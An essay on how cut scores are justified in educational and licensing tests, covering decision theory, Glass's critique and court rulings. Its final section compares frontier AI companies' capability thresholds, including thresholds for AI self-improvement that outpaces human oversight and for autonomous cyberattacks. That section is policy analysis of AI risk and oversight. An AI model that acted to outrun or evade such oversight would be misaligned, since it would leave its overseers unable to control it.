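If the job requires 70, a panel can set the cut score 5 points too high or too low and still make far fewer mistakes than a board that passes everyone. If the job requires only 60, most candidates are good enough, and a cut score of 65 leads to twice as many mistakes as passing everyone. The reply works best when many candidates clearly fall short. It can fail when nearly all of them are competent, as was probably true of the graduates whom Schoon, Gullion and Ferrara's committees would have failed. Glass could add that someone has to choose between the two columns, and that the choice can't be based on the test.

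Some defenders of cut scores also hoped that having a test would itself make pupils work harder. If they were right, a test that almost nobody fails could still do a lot of good, and a count of wrong decisions would not include that benefit. Shepard considered this a question for research. The National Institute of Education had just commissioned an evaluation of minimum competency testing, and she wanted to know whether pupils who barely passed would have scored as incompetent without the incentive. Tests could also create harmful incentives. Linn cites Mehrens and Cizek's warnings that schools may treat the minimum as the maximum and that more students may drop out.

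According to *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods*, the debate was "as short as it was intense", and people went on setting standards without any visible consensus on a theoretical foundation. This fits Scriven's view that the decisions would be made without waiting for a better theory. But it isn't strong evidence that all of them were necessary, since state legislatures and boards had begun requiring many of them only a few years earlier.

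### Diagnosing pupils, certifying people and judging programs

Shepard's main contribution to this part of the dispute was to consider the reply separately for three uses of tests. In the first, diagnosis, a teacher decides what one pupil should do next. Cut scores can be rough here because teachers can detect and correct their mistakes. A pupil who moves on too early will struggle with the new material, or the next review test will show the gap. If many pupils struggle, and the teacher has ruled out poor instruction and other missing skills, the cut score was probably too low. False fails may be harder to notice, because a pupil who repeats a unit she already knew will do well on it, and her teacher may credit the repetition.

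Certification is different because the result goes to outsiders and is harder to undo. Shepard counted both professional licenses and high school diplomas as certification and accepted that both needed a cut score. She advised combining judgments of the test's content with direct attention to passing rates. A board could license incompetent doctors from a weak class if it looked only at passing rates, or fail half of a good class if it looked only at content.

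Linn agreed in 2003 that licensing and graduation tests both need a cut score, but he thought judges were better placed to choose one for licensing. They know that they are protecting the public from incompetent practitioners, and they may also know what share of past candidates passed, whereas judges for a graduation test have a vaguer purpose. Shepard's second condition also raises a problem for diplomas but not for licenses, because schools were awarding diplomas on the basis of courses and grades long before minimum competency tests. A state that introduces a test therefore adds a veto to an existing decision. The roughly 1,300 Florida seniors who met every requirement except the test would have graduated without it. To defend failing them, the state needs evidence that the test revealed something important that twelve years of schooling had not, or that it made other pupils learn more.

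Some decisions require a cut score that someone other than the tester can choose. Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit, are graded from 1 to 5. The exam's makers still have to set the four cut scores that separate the grades, but people at each college, who know what their own courses require, decide which grade earns credit.

The third use is judging a program, such as a school's reading curriculum. Shepard advised against cut scores here because nobody has to sort individual pupils. Comparing failure rates between subjects can also mislead, because the standard in one subject may be more lenient than in the other. Florida's spending on remedial mathematics showed this problem. Some programs added a second cutoff, requiring 80 percent of pupils to master 80 percent of the objectives, which made it even harder to tell how much anyone had learned.

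A passing rate also leaves out gains that don't take a pupil across the cut score. Suppose every pupil's score rises by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the cut score is at the old median, the passing rate rises from 50 to 60 percent. If 98 percent were already passing, it rises to about 99 percent. If the cut score is at the 87th percentile, where the National Assessment put "proficient" for fourth-grade mathematics in 1990, it rises from 13 to 19 percent. The pupils have improved by the same amount in all three cases. A school that wanted to raise its passing rate with little effort could coach the pupils just below the cut score and neglect the rest.

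Linn described four uses of performance standards (urging people to do better, illustrating goals, holding schools accountable and certifying students) and thought that only the last required a cut score. In the 1990s, a national panel on educational goals defined performance standards as specifying "how good is good enough", but Linn complained that it never answered "good enough for what?" Very ambitious standards seemed fairly harmless while missing them had no consequences. Then the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every pupil to be proficient by 2014 and set severe sanctions for schools that fell behind schedule. No country was close to that goal in eighth-grade mathematics by the National Assessment's definition of "proficient".

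Each state measured its progress under the law with its own tests and standards. In eighth-grade mathematics, Arizona's starting point was 7 percent proficient and North Carolina's was 74.6 percent, though their proficiency rates on the National Assessment were 21 and 30 percent. Schools' obligations therefore depended much more on how strict their state had been than on what their pupils knew. Linn concluded that insisting on performance standards where they served no essential purpose did more harm than good. Glass seems to have been right in this case that having no standard would have been better, since Congress could have measured progress without defining "proficient".

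### Weighing false passes against false fails

Where a board does have to pass or fail people, decision theory offers a way to take account of the harm from each kind of mistake. Suppose a false fail costs a and a false pass costs b, and a candidate's score implies a probability p that she meets the performance standard. Failing her is a mistake if she is competent, so its expected cost is p × a. Passing her is a mistake if she isn't, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × b. Passing her is the better choice when p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b, which is the same as

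p > b/(a + b).

If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, the board should pass anyone who is more likely than not to be competent. If a false pass is nine times as bad, the board should require a probability of competence above 0.9. The board only needs to judge how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so it doesn't have to put a dollar value on either.

To turn this probability into a cut score, the board has to know how accurate the test is and how able the candidates are. The next table uses the same invented test and candidates, with a performance standard of 70.

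| Harm of a false pass compared with a false fail | Required probability of competence | Cut score | Candidates who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-third as bad | 0.25 | 67.6 | 70% |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | 69.7 | 61% |
| Twice as bad | 0.67 | 71.1 | 54% |
| Three times as bad | 0.75 | 71.9 | 51% |
| Nine times as bad | 0.90 | 73.8 | 42% |

Glass objected that a and b are matters of judgment, and that different people would choose very different values. Someone would have to weigh the harm of passing a student who later drops out of college against the harm of failing one who would have graduated. He wrote that the method only postpones the arbitrariness to the final stage, where "inevitably, it is encountered". Shepard agreed that the literature gave almost no advice on choosing the numbers. Choosing them means deciding, for example, how much a diploma is worth to a weak student looking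 for a job, and how much other people lose if employers stop trusting diplomas. She preferred simple ratios because they make it obvious that the judgment is subjective, and she advised administrators to see how the passing rate changes between ratios of, say, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1.

In the table, that change lowers the passing rate by less than 4 percentage points. A board that knows false passes are worse, but not by how much, can still get a useful answer. The objection is stronger when people disagree about which mistake is worse. One board member might consider a false pass three times as bad as a false fail, and another only a third as bad. Their cut scores would be about 4 points apart, and almost a fifth of the candidates would pass or fail depending on which cut score the board used.

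Van der Linden replied in *Some Thoughts on the Use of Decision Theory to Set Cutoff Scores* (1984) that Glass had mistaken decision theory for a method of setting standards and then criticized it for relying on a standard. According to van der Linden, examiners have two separate problems. They first have to choose a standard on the scale of true scores, which they can do with a method like Angoff's. They then have to decide whom to pass on the basis of an imperfect test, and decision theory addresses only this second problem. It therefore has to follow a standard-setting method and can't replace one.

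The table shows this. If the test had no measurement error, every candidate's p would be either 0 or 1, and every row would have a cut score of 70 however wrong passes and wrong fails were weighted. The weights only determine how cautious to be about error, and the 70 has to come from somewhere else. Van der Linden is correct about what the theory does, but he concedes Glass's main point. Glass had already allowed that the statisticians' answers were "correct and valid given the premises", but he complained that the statisticians started after someone else had chosen the standard and never asked how that person had justified it.

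The reply also leaves a and b to judgment. Van der Linden hoped that computer programs would help people choose these values, and a program called CADA was already guiding people through the choice. Other programs could show how much a and b can change before the best cut score does. If the cut score hardly changes over the whole range of plausible values, people who disagree about a and b can still agree on the cut score. Such programs can make one person's judgments more consistent, but they don't determine whose judgments should count. In selection for jobs or colleges, van der Linden favored the view that a procedure is fair if it reflects the values of everyone involved. For a medical exam, that would presumably include patients as well as examiners and candidates.

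The simple rule also treats every false pass as equally bad, which is odd if ability is a continuum, because passing someone just short of the standard does much less harm than passing someone far below it. Van der Linden and Mellenbergh proposed a version in 1977 in which the harm from an error grows in proportion to the candidate's distance from the standard. In the example, if that harm grows nine times as fast below the standard as above it, the cut score is about 72.5 instead of 73.8. The board would then have to judge how harm grows with distance, as well as the ratio of harm between false passes and false fails.

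The best cut score can also depend on the other candidates. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut score in the example is 69.7 for a group that averages 72. It falls to about 67.9 for a group that averages 85 and rises to about 71.4 for one that averages 60, because a low score from a member of a strong group is more likely to be bad luck. Van der Linden saw an advantage in this, because students who slack off as a group will face a higher cut score the next time. But a candidate who scores 69 would pass in the strong group and fail in the weak one, and she could reasonably object that her classmates' ability has nothing to do with her competence. Examiners can avoid this by using minimax theory, which guards against the worst case and generally doesn't require knowing how able the group is.

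Van der Linden ended with the motto "As long as the perfect is impossible, the best should be preferred." Glass could have accepted it, because he thought that in many cases the best option was not to classify people at all. The formula compares only passing and failing, so it can't show whether he was right. That would require comparing the total losses from using the test with the losses from managing without it.

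### Judging change instead of level

Glass's alternative for school programs was to ask only whether performance had gone up or down. He argued that the level of a score depends too much on how hard the questions are, that judges disagree about what should follow from it, and that nobody can relate it to success in later life. But almost everyone agrees that better reading is good and worse reading is bad. He extended the idea to other comparisons, such as experiments and tests that rank pupils. He thought that education had virtually no absolute standards of value, and that people should replace "good" and "bad" with "better" and "worse".

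He applied the same idea to policy when he advised the Florida district, which redefined "mentally retarded" in 1975, to make the change in small steps. But the advice still relied on judgments of level. The administrators wanted a change because they thought 10 percent of pupils was too many, and they would have needed some idea of the right share to know when to stop. In the meantime, each pupil would still have been either in a special class or out of one.

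Glass admitted that his alternative brings back the original problem. A district that would replace its reading program after a 3-point fall in scores but not after a 2-point fall has set a cut score for change. He still thought the substitution had brought "considerable clarity and consensus". That seems fair for the direction of change. People who disagree about how well ten-year-olds should read can agree that a fall is bad, but they may disagree just as much about how large a fall is tolerable.

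Looking only at change also has a drawback that Glass didn't discuss. If half the pupils leaving a school can't read a bus timetable, down from 52 percent last year, the school has improved. A parent would still want to know that half can't read one, and would be right to think this too many. A well-chosen set of tasks can measure this share without a pass mark, and Glass had no objection to such tests. The parent's conclusion that half is too many is an absolute judgment of the kind he distrusted, but it doesn't seem capricious, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

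Linn later proposed several ways to measure progress without defining proficiency. A state could divide the change in its average score by the first year's standard deviation, so that a rise from 250 to 254 with a standard deviation of 40 would count as 0.1. It could compare the whole distribution of scores from year to year, which would show whether the weakest pupils had gained as much as the strongest. Or it could report the percentage of pupils who now score above the first year's median. If that percentage rose from 50 to 75 in one state and from 50 to 55 in another, the first state would have improved more by this measure. The median serves as a cut score here, but it is openly a convention, and its meaning doesn't depend on how strict each state's judges were.

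### Defending a cut score by its effects

Dorn directs his complaint about reform by deception at the argument that an imperfect standard is better than none. He has often heard people say that nobody should quibble about a test that gives schools "a kick in the pants". He compares their policy to a scarlet letter, meant to shame schools into improving. Under such a policy, he argues, the purpose of the test becomes ranking schools, and what pupils have learned hardly matters. He thinks this shows a profound distrust of democracy.

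This is a serious objection to defending cut scores as a source of pressure, but it is weaker against the argument that someone has to decide anyway. Dorn himself reads Scriven's reply as mainly about admissions tests, where the issue was whether the test predicted success well enough to be worth using. A college with 500 places and 2,000 applicants isn't deceiving anyone when it uses such a test, and it can explain its reasons to the people it rejects.

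Voters care about effects too, so caring about them isn't undemocratic in itself. The deception comes from giving the public a false reason. A nursing board could announce that it had to draw a line somewhere, that it considers a false pass three times as bad as a false fail, and that it chose its cut score accordingly. The exam would work just as well after the announcement, and the public could dispute the ratio. A state that set a high pass mark mainly to alarm its schools would have more to lose from saying so, because newspapers might then stop treating a low passing rate as proof that the schools were failing.

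## What makes a judged cut score defensible

A board can explain openly how it chose a cut score and still have chosen badly. Every cut score depends on judgment, so its defenders need a way to tell sound judgments from capricious ones. In the 1990s, Gregory Cizek based that distinction on the procedure used to set the score, and Michael Kane based it on the purpose of the test.

### Following rules and serving a purpose

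Cizek's 1993 definition, modeled on due process, requires people to properly follow a prescribed and rational system of rules. A panel therefore can't make up the rules after seeing who would fail, and an outsider can check the record for departures from them. Rationality is the most important condition, because someone can consistently follow a rule that is only a whim, as Glass's "liberal guy" did. But the definition doesn't explain what makes a rule rational.

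Professional standards can make the requirement more specific. According to Cizek, the testing profession in 1985 expected test makers to explain how and why they had set a cut score, describe the judges' qualifications, and show how misclassification would vary with the share of examinees who really belonged in each category.

The judgments themselves are harder to check. According to Cizek, the usual checks are whether the judges' ratings correlate, whether they match how hard the questions turned out to be, and whether they move closer together from one round to the next. The first and third measure only agreement, and the second catches only mistakes about how hard the questions are. A panel could do well on all three and still set a standard far too high for the job.

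Kane distinguishes the performance standard from the passing score. In *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (1994), he held that a decision based on a test is valid only to the extent that its passing score is appropriate. In *The Bar Examiner* (2002), he explained that defending such a decision takes two arguments: that the passing score reflects the performance standard, and that the performance standard is reasonable for the decision. Either argument can fail on its own, since a panel might accurately translate an unreasonably high standard into a score, or miscalculate the score for a reasonable one.

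Kane thought a vague performance standard was the more serious fault. Suppose lifeguards must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person. People may disagree about the distance, the time and the person's weight, but the purpose limits their disagreement. Without a defined performance standard, there is no clear basis for even an approximate passing score.

Kane found standards most defensible when they come from a definite task and failing at that task creates a specific risk. If a job regularly involves lifting 50 pounds, a test that requires applicants to lift 50 pounds doesn't seem arbitrary. Police and fire departments used to set minimum heights and weights as a rough substitute for strength, and American courts usually threw these out because employers couldn't connect them to the work. Kane preferred a research estimate that firefighting requires an aerobic capacity of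 about 33.5 milliliters of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. A department may still have to decide whether new recruits should exceed that minimum, because aerobic capacity declines with age.

Kane contrasted this with high school graduation tests, where the purpose of a diploma doesn't determine how much to require. Future engineers need a lot of mathematics, but many other people manage with arithmetic. Kane rejected Glass's blanket dismissal of standard setting, but he conceded that the standards for these tests are "necessarily quite arbitrary". He conceded a lot here, since these tests were among Glass's main targets.

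Kane and Kane (2018), in *Standard Setting 101*, described a passing score as a policy. It doesn't exist until some group adopts it, so it should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks, not by whether it is accurate. Their example is the income limit for a federal food program, then $1,307 a month. Someone who earns $1,308 is just as likely to go hungry, but setting the limit at $1,307 doesn't imply that hunger ends there. On this view a cut score can't be false, but it can be unreasonable, as the income limit would be if it excluded most of the people the program was meant to feed.

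A change in policy can also reclassify people who haven't changed. In June 1998, the National Institutes of Health lowered the line for being overweight from a body mass index of 28 to 25. For an adult 5 feet 6 inches tall, that lowered the line from about 170 pounds to 155. The change classified 29 million more Americans as overweight. It was based on research linking higher weights to disease, which supported the general location of the line but probably not the choice of 25 over 24.8.

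Kane and Kane make the same point with three imaginary drugs. The first does nothing until the dose approaches 30 and has its full effect just above 30, so its curve has the kind of sharp corner that Glass found persuasive. Even then, a doctor might choose 31 to avoid side effects, or 35 to be certain it works. The second drug's effect builds up gradually, and any dose from about 30 to 40, or even higher, could be reasonable. The third works slightly better at every higher dose, so its curve gives little indication of where to stop. They think that high-stakes exams usually resemble the third drug. In that case, evidence can put bounds on the cut score, but people have to choose within them by weighing the drawbacks of each option.

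This is a better account of reasonableness than Cizek's, but it is more permissive. If a cut score is a policy, a state can count a teacher shortage as a reason against a high one. Kane and Kane accept this up to a point, because they want a standard that protects the public without unduly restricting the supply of practitioners. They don't explain how to decide how much protection the public should give up for a larger supply.

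### What American courts have required

American courts have had to decide when a cut score is unlawful. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer must show that a hiring test is job related and consistent with business necessity if the test excludes one race or sex much more than another. A cutoff without that effect needs no such defense. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, add that a cutoff should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". This ties the cutoff to what real employees can do, so the people setting it don't have to imagine a borderline employee.

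In 1980 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the Guidelines in a case the Guardians Association had brought over New York City's police exam. The city had ranked the applicants by score, taken as many as it needed, and set the pass mark at 94 out of 100 so that the rest failed. The court was willing to accept that the exam tested relevant abilities but held that the city had used the scores unlawfully.

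Its reasons were partly statistical. For someone with a 94 percent chance on each of 100 questions, the standard error is

√(100 × 0.94 × 0.06) ≈ 2.4 points.

An applicant who scored 94 might therefore score anywhere from 89 to 99 on another version of the test. More than 10,000 applicants, 29 percent of the total, were within 2 points of the pass mark. If scores had been spread evenly, only about 5 percent would have been that close. The court added that failing by a single point doesn't by itself give anyone a legal claim, because every cutoff has some error.

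The city needed an independent basis for choosing 94. The court would have accepted a study of how scores relate to job performance, a professional estimate of the ability required or, at the very least, a logical break in the distribution of scores. A break is weak support because, although having fewer people near the line reduces misclassification, it doesn't show that the people above the line can do the job. The court would also have accepted a cutoff based on the number of vacancies if the city had shown that higher scorers made better officers. The city would then have been hiring the best applicants and wouldn't have needed a performance standard.

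The Third Circuit set a stricter legal test in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999). SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6 percent of men and 6.7 percent of women passed. Paul Davis, the physiologist who recommended the run, had first asked twenty experienced officers, who estimated that an officer in full gear should be able to run a mile in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected their figure because anyone could meet it, which is an odd objection, since an employer may not need a running test if anyone can run as fast as the job requires. He then decided that officers needed an aerobic capacity of 50, but lowered it to 42.5, the level the 12-minute run measures, after seeing that 50 would have a "draconian" effect on women.

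The trial court upheld the run, but the Third Circuit vacated that judgment and sent the case back. It held that a cutoff with a discriminatory effect must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. An expert's judgment wasn't enough, especially since the trial court's opinion didn't explain why 42.5 was sufficient when Davis had just found that officers needed 50. SEPTA's studies weren't enough either, because they showed at most that fitter officers performed better. One of its experts had testified that arrests rose linearly with aerobic capacity, so any cutoff could be justified, whereas Glass concluded from a similar premise that no cutoff could be justified.

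The Third Circuit eventually upheld the same cut score of 42.5 in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002), with one judge dissenting. The main new evidence was a study of twelve job standards, in which people who passed the run succeeded 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 20 percent for people who failed it. The plaintiffs replied that some of those who failed could still do the job. Glass had argued the same way against minimal competence. The court answered that "minimum qualifications" means a likelihood of being able to do the job, not just some chance of doing it. It also said that SEPTA couldn't demand a run so fast that it predicted success every time.

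The study is good evidence that the cutoff wasn't far too high, but it doesn't favor 42.5 over nearby values. Suppose six equally large groups of applicants have capacities of 34, 37, 40, 43, 46 and 49, and succeed 5, 10, 30, 70, 85 and 95 percent of the time. If the cutoff is between 40 and 43, those who pass succeed 83 percent of the time on average and those who fail 15 percent. If it is between 37 and 40, the figures are 70 and 7.5 percent, which also fit the ranges the court relied on. The dissenting judge had other evidence against the cutoff. Serving officers regularly failed to reach it with no demonstrable effect on public safety, and a woman SEPTA hired by mistake after she failed the run went on to win commendations.

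A cut score can be chosen capriciously and become defensible later. Davis gave no adequate reason for 42.5 in 1991, but by 2002 SEPTA had evidence that a cut score near it was reasonable. Courts are right to be wary of evidence an employer gathers after being sued, but they should still consider it, because the cut score affects applicants and passengers however it was chosen.

Federal policy turned against this body of law in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines embody an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Mondaq reports that under the department's approach, employers would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". That standard would prohibit little more than capricious cutoffs, whereas the 1999 ruling also prohibited discriminatory cutoffs set higher than the job required.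 According to the National Law Review, the commission that enforces Title VII projected that it would issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its part of the Guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that rescinding the Guidelines doesn't end employers' liability for unequal effects.

### Two standards that gave way to pass rates

The cut scores on Georgia's exam for new teachers and the landscape architects' licensing exam are harder to judge than the liberal guy's two-thirds. In both cases, officials set a standard by a recognized method, then changed the result because too few people would pass. Shepard took these examples from papers by Rentz and Kleinke to show how embarrassing it can be to ignore passing rates until the end, not to expose scandals.

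Georgia did not clearly violate Cizek's definition, because a panel only recommends a number and the state was free to reject it. But Georgia had very little room to go lower, because it had already subtracted three standard errors from a deliberately low standard. Someone whose true score equaled the original standard would have failed only about once in 740 attempts, and someone three standard errors below it would have passed half the time.

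Shepard's advice to choose a standard by its passing rate applies within the range of credible standards, and Georgia had already gone below what it considered the bottom of that range. If the first standard was a mistake and competent teachers were failing, the state should have lowered it even without a shortage. If the standard was right, the state preferred weak teachers to empty classrooms. That may have been a reasonable policy, but the certificate no longer meant what the state had said it meant. Temporary permits would have filled the classrooms without changing the standard.

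The landscape architects' committee can defend its cut score more easily than its procedure. The state boards' expectation that more people would pass was some evidence that the Angoff standard was too high. Nedelsky's method is also recognized, so the lower cut score may well have been within the credible range. But the committee switched methods because it wanted a higher passing rate, and a committee that knows which method is usually more lenient can pick its method to get the result it wants. If the committee then followed Nedelsky's rules exactly, it satisfied Cizek's definition, which covers how a panel carries out a method but is much less clear about why the panel chose it.

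It could have reached the same cut score openly by keeping Angoff's method, reporting the result, and announcing that it had subtracted points because the boards believed more candidates were competent. Anyone who disagreed could then have asked the boards for their evidence. A reader who sees only "Nedelsky method" in a report would not know there was anything to ask about.

### When the procedure hides the number

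The landscape architects' case supports a more general objection, that an elaborate procedure can make a number look better justified than it is. Shepard liked Angoff's method because it left the guesswork visible, and thought judges would treat the cut score with proper caution only if they felt uneasy about their probability estimates.

The method Ronald Berk proposed in 1976 relies on a judgment that is easy to miss because the cut score comes from test data. The researcher tests one group of pupils who have been taught the subject and another who haven't, then sets the cut score at the point that best separates them. Nobody has to say which pupils are masters, but Shepard pointed out that someone has to decide that the instruction was effective enough to produce masters. If the first group has another month of good lessons, its scores rise and the cut score tends to rise too, even though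 the amount a pupil needs to know hasn't changed.

Kane's two kinds of ambiguity explain why a more sophisticated method often doesn't help. He wrote in The Bar Examiner that much of the added sophistication reduces the variation in the passing score once the performance standard is fixed. A panel that rates each question three times and fits a statistical model to the ratings may get a very stable number, but if its members never settled what the examinee has to be able to do, that stability doesn't justify the number. The decimal in SEPTA's 42.5 similarly suggested a precision that Davis, who had started at 50, didn't have.

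A cruder method would not make a cut score more defensible. Requiring two-thirds on every test is a very simple rule, and the twenty officers' 11.78 minutes was a plain estimate but still had two decimal places. Averaging over many judges reduces individual mistakes, and detailed records let other people find the ones that remain. Kane and Kane note that a panel's data can yield a range of reasonable scores as well as a single suggested one. Publishing that range would keep the benefits of a careful procedure and show how much of the final choice was judgment.

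### Five questions to ask of a cut score

1. Does the purpose need a line? Kane, whom Cizek quotes, wanted people to consider this before they chose a method. The answer can also be that the purpose needs a line, but a different one. New York had to turn most applicants away, but the court noted that it could have drawn lots among everyone above a properly justified pass mark. The exam would then have had to identify only adequate officers, not the best ones.

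2. Did someone define the performance standard before choosing the number? It should be possible to state the standard without mentioning the test. "Can bring back an unconscious swimmer" meets this condition, and "gets 70 percent right" doesn't. For a job with many tasks, the definition also has to cover uneven candidates. Kane gives the case of two people who are each strong where the other is weak. A total score treats them as equals, which is fine only if strength at one task really makes up for weakness at the other.

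3. Do the reasons exclude clearly higher and clearly lower points? "More is better" is a reason against low cut scores only, and by itself it would push the line up forever. Concern about failing too many people has the opposite defect. A defensible cut score needs at least one reason on each side, though the reasons don't have to meet at a single point.

4. Were the judges qualified and independent, and did anyone report their disagreement? Shepard thought it more important for high school tests than for professional exams to include people with different values, because the choice is more political. She also wanted organizers to publish and discuss large differences instead of hiding them behind an average. For North Carolina's test, Jaeger advised adopting the lowest standard that any of the groups set. That is a clear rule for handling disagreement, though it gives the most lenient group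 a veto. SEPTA had twenty qualified judges and let one consultant overrule them.

5. Did the authority fix the line before it saw the results, and move it only for reasons it stated? This doesn't require ignorance of the likely consequences. Shepard wanted judges to see how earlier examinees had done and to estimate how many would fail. But once the results are in, officials know who gains from each possible change, and an unexplained move looks like a favor to someone. Georgia could have met this condition by showing that good teachers were failing.

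A missing performance standard is harder to repair than missing evidence or unpublished disagreement among judges. SEPTA found evidence for its cutoff a decade late, and a board can publish its judges' disagreements at any time. But without a performance standard, nobody can tell whether new evidence supports the cut score or counts against it.

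## The claim that AI capability thresholds lack a principled basis

AI companies also need to define a standard before they can test for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published policies built around capability thresholds. These are levels of ability that require new safeguards. Critics make four complaints that need different answers: the thresholds don't follow from any stated limit on risk, their wording is vague, the tests may not measure the capability, and each company judges its own models.

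### What the thresholds trigger

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their policies, so the wording that older papers quote may no longer apply.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic then maintains protections including filters on dangerous requests, access controls, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to these whatever its competitors do. Anthropic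 also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them alone. This version of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the goal. OpenAI requires safeguards against High capabilities before release, and against Critical capabilities during development as well. It promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards.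 Astra became OpenAI's first model at this level in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Google DeepMind calls its most serious thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in some areas. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks, which now includes measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

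### A description and a test result

Like performance standards, these thresholds are descriptions in words. To find out whether a model meets one, a company runs proxy tests, evaluations whose scores stand in for a capability that nobody can test directly. OpenAI, for example, can't give a novice a model to see whether they produce a biological weapon, so it has to infer the answer from safer tasks and experts' interpretations of the results.

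Threshold descriptions and the tests for them usually appear in different places. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 blog post, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests. OpenAI describes them when it releases a model. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has one section on the evaluations for High biological capabilities and another on those for Critical ones. The cybersecurity heading is worded more cautiously and mentions only evaluations that "inform the assessment" of Critical capabilities. Outsiders can therefore read the threshold years in advance, but they may not learn how OpenAI tested for it until the model is released.

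Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It then switched to requiring an argument that a model was still far enough from the threshold. It thought fixed tests could miss new risks or lead to too much caution, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin, because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough for anyone to determine how large the margin should be.

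This removes one of the things Glass criticized, since there may no longer be a number like 85 percent to defend. But someone still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision is harder for an outsider to check than a pass mark.

Kane's two arguments for a passing score also apply to AI capability thresholds. A company has to show that its test results reflect the capability it described, and that this capability is a reasonable trigger for the safeguards.

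### No stated limit on risk

The complaint about risk comes from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a direct limit on acceptable risk. In their example, the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They considered such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

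Companies have mostly not taken up the idea. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and the lack of a quantitative limit on risk was one of the most common gaps. A company that adopted every good practice found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent. The choice of criteria is a judgment, so I wouldn't read much into the difference between a score of 35 and one of 40. The review also predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies.

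OpenAI gives only part of a risk threshold. It defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. Its High level covers capabilities that "significantly" increase existing risks. Anthropic likewise compares the consequences of the worst novel weapons to those of COVID-19 but doesn't say what probability of an attack would be too high.

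The gap matters when two companies set thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that AI will speed up AI research until oversight can't keep pace. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress runs at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Progress multiplies, so if better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate produces an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

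A superhuman research agent would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. So would producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if that pace lasted for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation normally took about 20 weeks. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds on the same baseline, using Anthropic's illustrative ninefold gain.

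| | Normal pace | Anthropic's line | OpenAI's Critical line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of progress | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Time for one model generation | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Gain in one year | 9-fold | 81-fold | about 59,000-fold |

The comparison is rough, because the companies measure progress differently and attach different responses to their thresholds. OpenAI promised to halt development, while Anthropic promised security projects, closer monitoring of its own research and public reports. It makes sense for a harsher response to have a higher threshold. Still, the worry about oversight supports a threshold somewhere in this range without giving a reason to choose 2 over 3, or 5 over 4. Of the four senses of "arbitrary", "underdetermined" fits this complaint best.

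### Words that allow several readings

Many thresholds rely on an imaginary person, much as Nedelsky and Angoff relied on a borderline examinee. Anthropic refers to someone with an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's High level for self-improvement refers to a "highly performant mid-career research engineer". A model reaches that level if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them such an engineer as an assistant. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that only one of two models released together reached it. People who run a research lab probably have a decent idea of what a mid-career engineer can do, but two of them may have different engineers in mind.

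In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, Pistillo (2025) wanted companies to be more specific. He proposed that standards bodies draw up a shared list of precursory capabilities, the simpler abilities that make up a dangerous one, which every policy could refer to. Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally failed to specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

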